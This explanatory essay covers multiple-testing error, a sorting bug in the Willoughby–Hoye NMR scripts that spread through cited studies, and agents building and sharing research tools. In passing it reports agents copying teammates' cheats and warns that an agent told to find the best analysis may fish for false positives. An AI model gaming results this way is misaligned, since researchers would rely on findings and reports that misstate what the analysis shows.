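Twenty methods applied to the same data give less than 64%, because their errors are related. If chance has made the treated cells look unusual, most methods will be misled together, and if it hasn't, most will correctly find nothing. In the extreme case, all 20 methods always agree, and trying them all is no worse than trying one. Here is the chance of at least one false positive if every pair of test statistics has the same correlation:

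| Correlation between the 20 tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | about 42% |
| 0.9 | about 15% |
| 1 | 5% |

These are illustrations too, but they show that even very similar methods can triple the error rate. People were choosing among analyses long before agents existed, but trying 20 programs used to take weeks, and an agent can do it in an afternoon. Nobody has to intend to deceive, because an instruction such as "find the analysis that works best" may be enough if the agent takes a positive result as a sign that the analysis worked.

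The biologist can prevent this by choosing one method before seeing the data. The biologist can instead divide the 5% by the number of analyses, so that each of the 20 has to meet a 0.25% level, but this works only if somebody has counted them all.

### One fault in many studies

In 2014, Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to identifying small molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). An NMR instrument records a signal for each type of atom in a molecule, and the signal's position, called the chemical shift, depends on the atom's surroundings. Chemists calculate the shifts expected for each possible structure, then choose the structure that best matches the measurements. The guide included Python scripts, now known as the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, for part of this calculation.

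A flexible molecule has several shapes, and the predicted shift is an average over them in which common shapes count for more. The scripts took each shape's energy, which determines how common it is, from one file and its shifts from another. They paired the files by their position in two lists from the operating system. On some computers the lists came in different orders, so one shape's shifts received another shape's weight. For example, if 90% of molecules have a shape with a shift of 170 and the other 10% have one with a shift of 180:

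```
correct:      0.9 × 170 + 0.1 × 180 = 171
wrong pairs:  0.1 × 170 + 0.9 × 180 = 179
```

The fault went unreported until 2019. Philip Williams of the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa was studying cyanobacteria compounds that might be useful against cancer. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, the graduate student Yuheng Luo tried to verify the group's results and got different numbers. Students in the group then found that the answer depended on the computer's operating system. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives one set of values: the correct 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, 172.7 on macOS Mojave, and 172.4 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

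Errors this small are hard to notice because the wrong values are plausible. Chemistry World points out that the errors could be much larger for other molecules, since the scripts could mix up any two shapes. Chemists who reran the scripts on the same computer would probably have got the same wrong answer.

By then 158 studies had cited the 2014 guide. Some chemists had cited it without using the scripts, including Rob Keyzers of Victoria University of Wellington, who told Vice that his group hadn't used them. Nobody can tell from the published papers how many studies are wrong, because the papers rarely mention the operating system. The Hawaiʻi team released a version of the scripts that sorts the files and, as ChemistryViews reports, alerts the user to potential problems. The journal published an *Addendum* (2020) to the guide the following July.

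People wrote these scripts without AI help. The case shows how widely a fault can spread once a method becomes popular, and how little the scientific record helps in tracing it. Li and colleagues cite other software errors that affected published work, including one in a NASA model of the Martian climate.

### When agents use tools from other agents

Agents increasingly find their own tools. Zitnik Lab's *Single Cell Tools* lists functions that an agent can call to get information about packages such as scvi-tools. Agents also write tools and skills, so an agent can already choose one that another agent wrote and pass its results to a third agent.

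The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence about what might happen. Fixed, tested tools made agents more accurate, but agents also overlooked good skills and copied teammates' cheats. None of these experiments followed a research field over time.

The rest is conjecture. Errors might build up along a chain of tools. If each of ten tools has a 95% chance of being right for the job, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Agreement between tools might also be weaker evidence that they are right if the same model wrote them all.

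An agent that chooses a tool by its documentation may favour whichever has the most impressive description, and a model can write an impressive description for any program. But an agent could also read the manuals of all 140 integration tools, run the promising ones on part of the user's data, and check each for reported bugs, which hardly any biologist has time to do. Agents are more likely to choose well if test results are available in a form they can read.

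### The case for more methods

Agents also make it easier to repair software. Mangul and colleagues traced failed installations to faults such as invalid file paths and unavailable dependencies, which a coding agent can often fix. Even a simple repair program that used no AI, written by Trisovic and colleagues, fixed about a quarter of the scripts that had failed.

Li and colleagues estimate that in 1,000 attempts to reuse research software, agents could get between 69 and 280 more analyses to run, saving researchers roughly 80 to 330 hours. They use a failure rate of between 27.6% and 56%, and assume that agents could prevent a quarter to a half of the failures. They call these estimates very rough. An analysis that runs can also still be wrong. The Willoughby–Hoye scripts ran without error messages on every system that the Hawaiʻi team tried, including those where they gave wrong results.

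If an AI agent doesn't write a new program, the program may never be written. Li and colleagues point out that many scientists never had the engineering help to build the tools they wanted. A narrow package that serves one laboratory well can be worthwhile even if nobody else installs it, and any errors in it do limited damage.

Variety can also expose fragile findings. People found the chemistry fault by running the same scripts on different computers. Similarly, the 20 analyses that give a biologist too many chances of a false positive become a useful check if the biologist publishes them all. An effect that appears at a similar size in 18 of 20 suitable analyses doesn't depend much on the choice of method, while one that appears in only three is suspect. Agents make this practical and can log every analysis automatically. But the methods have to be suitable, because adding 15 poor ones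 could make a real effect look fragile.

So the outcome depends partly on whether the work of checking methods shrinks as fast as the work of writing them. It had not in the eight projects that Li and colleagues describe. In seven of them, people still put most of their effort into verification, and Li and colleagues conclude that validation remains the bottleneck.

### What a field can do

A shared live benchmark would help most with weak testing. Its organisers run every new method on the same data with the same code, and keep adding datasets so that developers can't tune their programs to the old ones. This could move a field from the weak row of the table above towards the strict one. It may also discourage unnecessary tools. Zappia and Theis found that a shrinking share of new single-cell tools put cells in developmental order. They suggest that the field may already have established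 methods that worked well, or that researchers may have lost enthusiasm after seeing the limitations. A benchmark tests methods only on the tasks it includes, and somebody has to pay for the computing.

Registries can warn users about known faults. The entry for the Willoughby–Hoye scripts in RRID, a system of permanent identifiers for research tools, now warns about the bug. If papers gave this kind of identifier along with the exact version and operating system, their authors could quickly find out whether a newly discovered bug affected their work. Agents could look up every tool before running it. But people have to maintain registries, and they don't keep up with new software. Hornik and colleagues report that CRAN's curated guides, which recommend packages by topic, covered about 22% of its active packages at the end of 2025.

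Contributing to existing tools keeps users and reviewers on the same software. Li and colleagues advise developers to contact the maintainers well before a rewrite is ready, and to agree on compatibility, bug reports and credit. Different tools can also be built on shared packages. scverse's *Packages maintained by core team* describes how the consortium jointly maintains packages that many other single-cell tools depend on, including common data formats. A new method that uses those formats is easier to compare with existing methods. When everyone uses one program, a single fault affects them all, so a field's default method needs a second implementation.

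AI may save reviewers some time. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes a trial at a bioinformatics conference that already had a detailed scoring guide, which included whether the code was publicly available. Using AI to check such criteria gives reviewers more time for harder questions, but publicly available code can still be wrong.

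All of this needs money, and Mangul and colleagues note that developers can lose funding for even the most widely used tools. Google DeepMind wants funders to pay for more laboratory capacity to test AI-generated ideas, and the same argument applies to software. A grant for a new method could set aside part of its budget for an outside test and several years of maintenance.

Agents could reduce the cost of maintenance but not remove it. NumPy, a library that much of scientific Python depends on, merged 326 changes labelled as maintenance in 2025. Li and colleagues calculate that if agents saved two hours on each, the project would gain about 650 hours a year, worth $49,000 to $98,000. They assume no saving on reviewing, testing or approving releases, so NumPy would still need people with paid time for that work.
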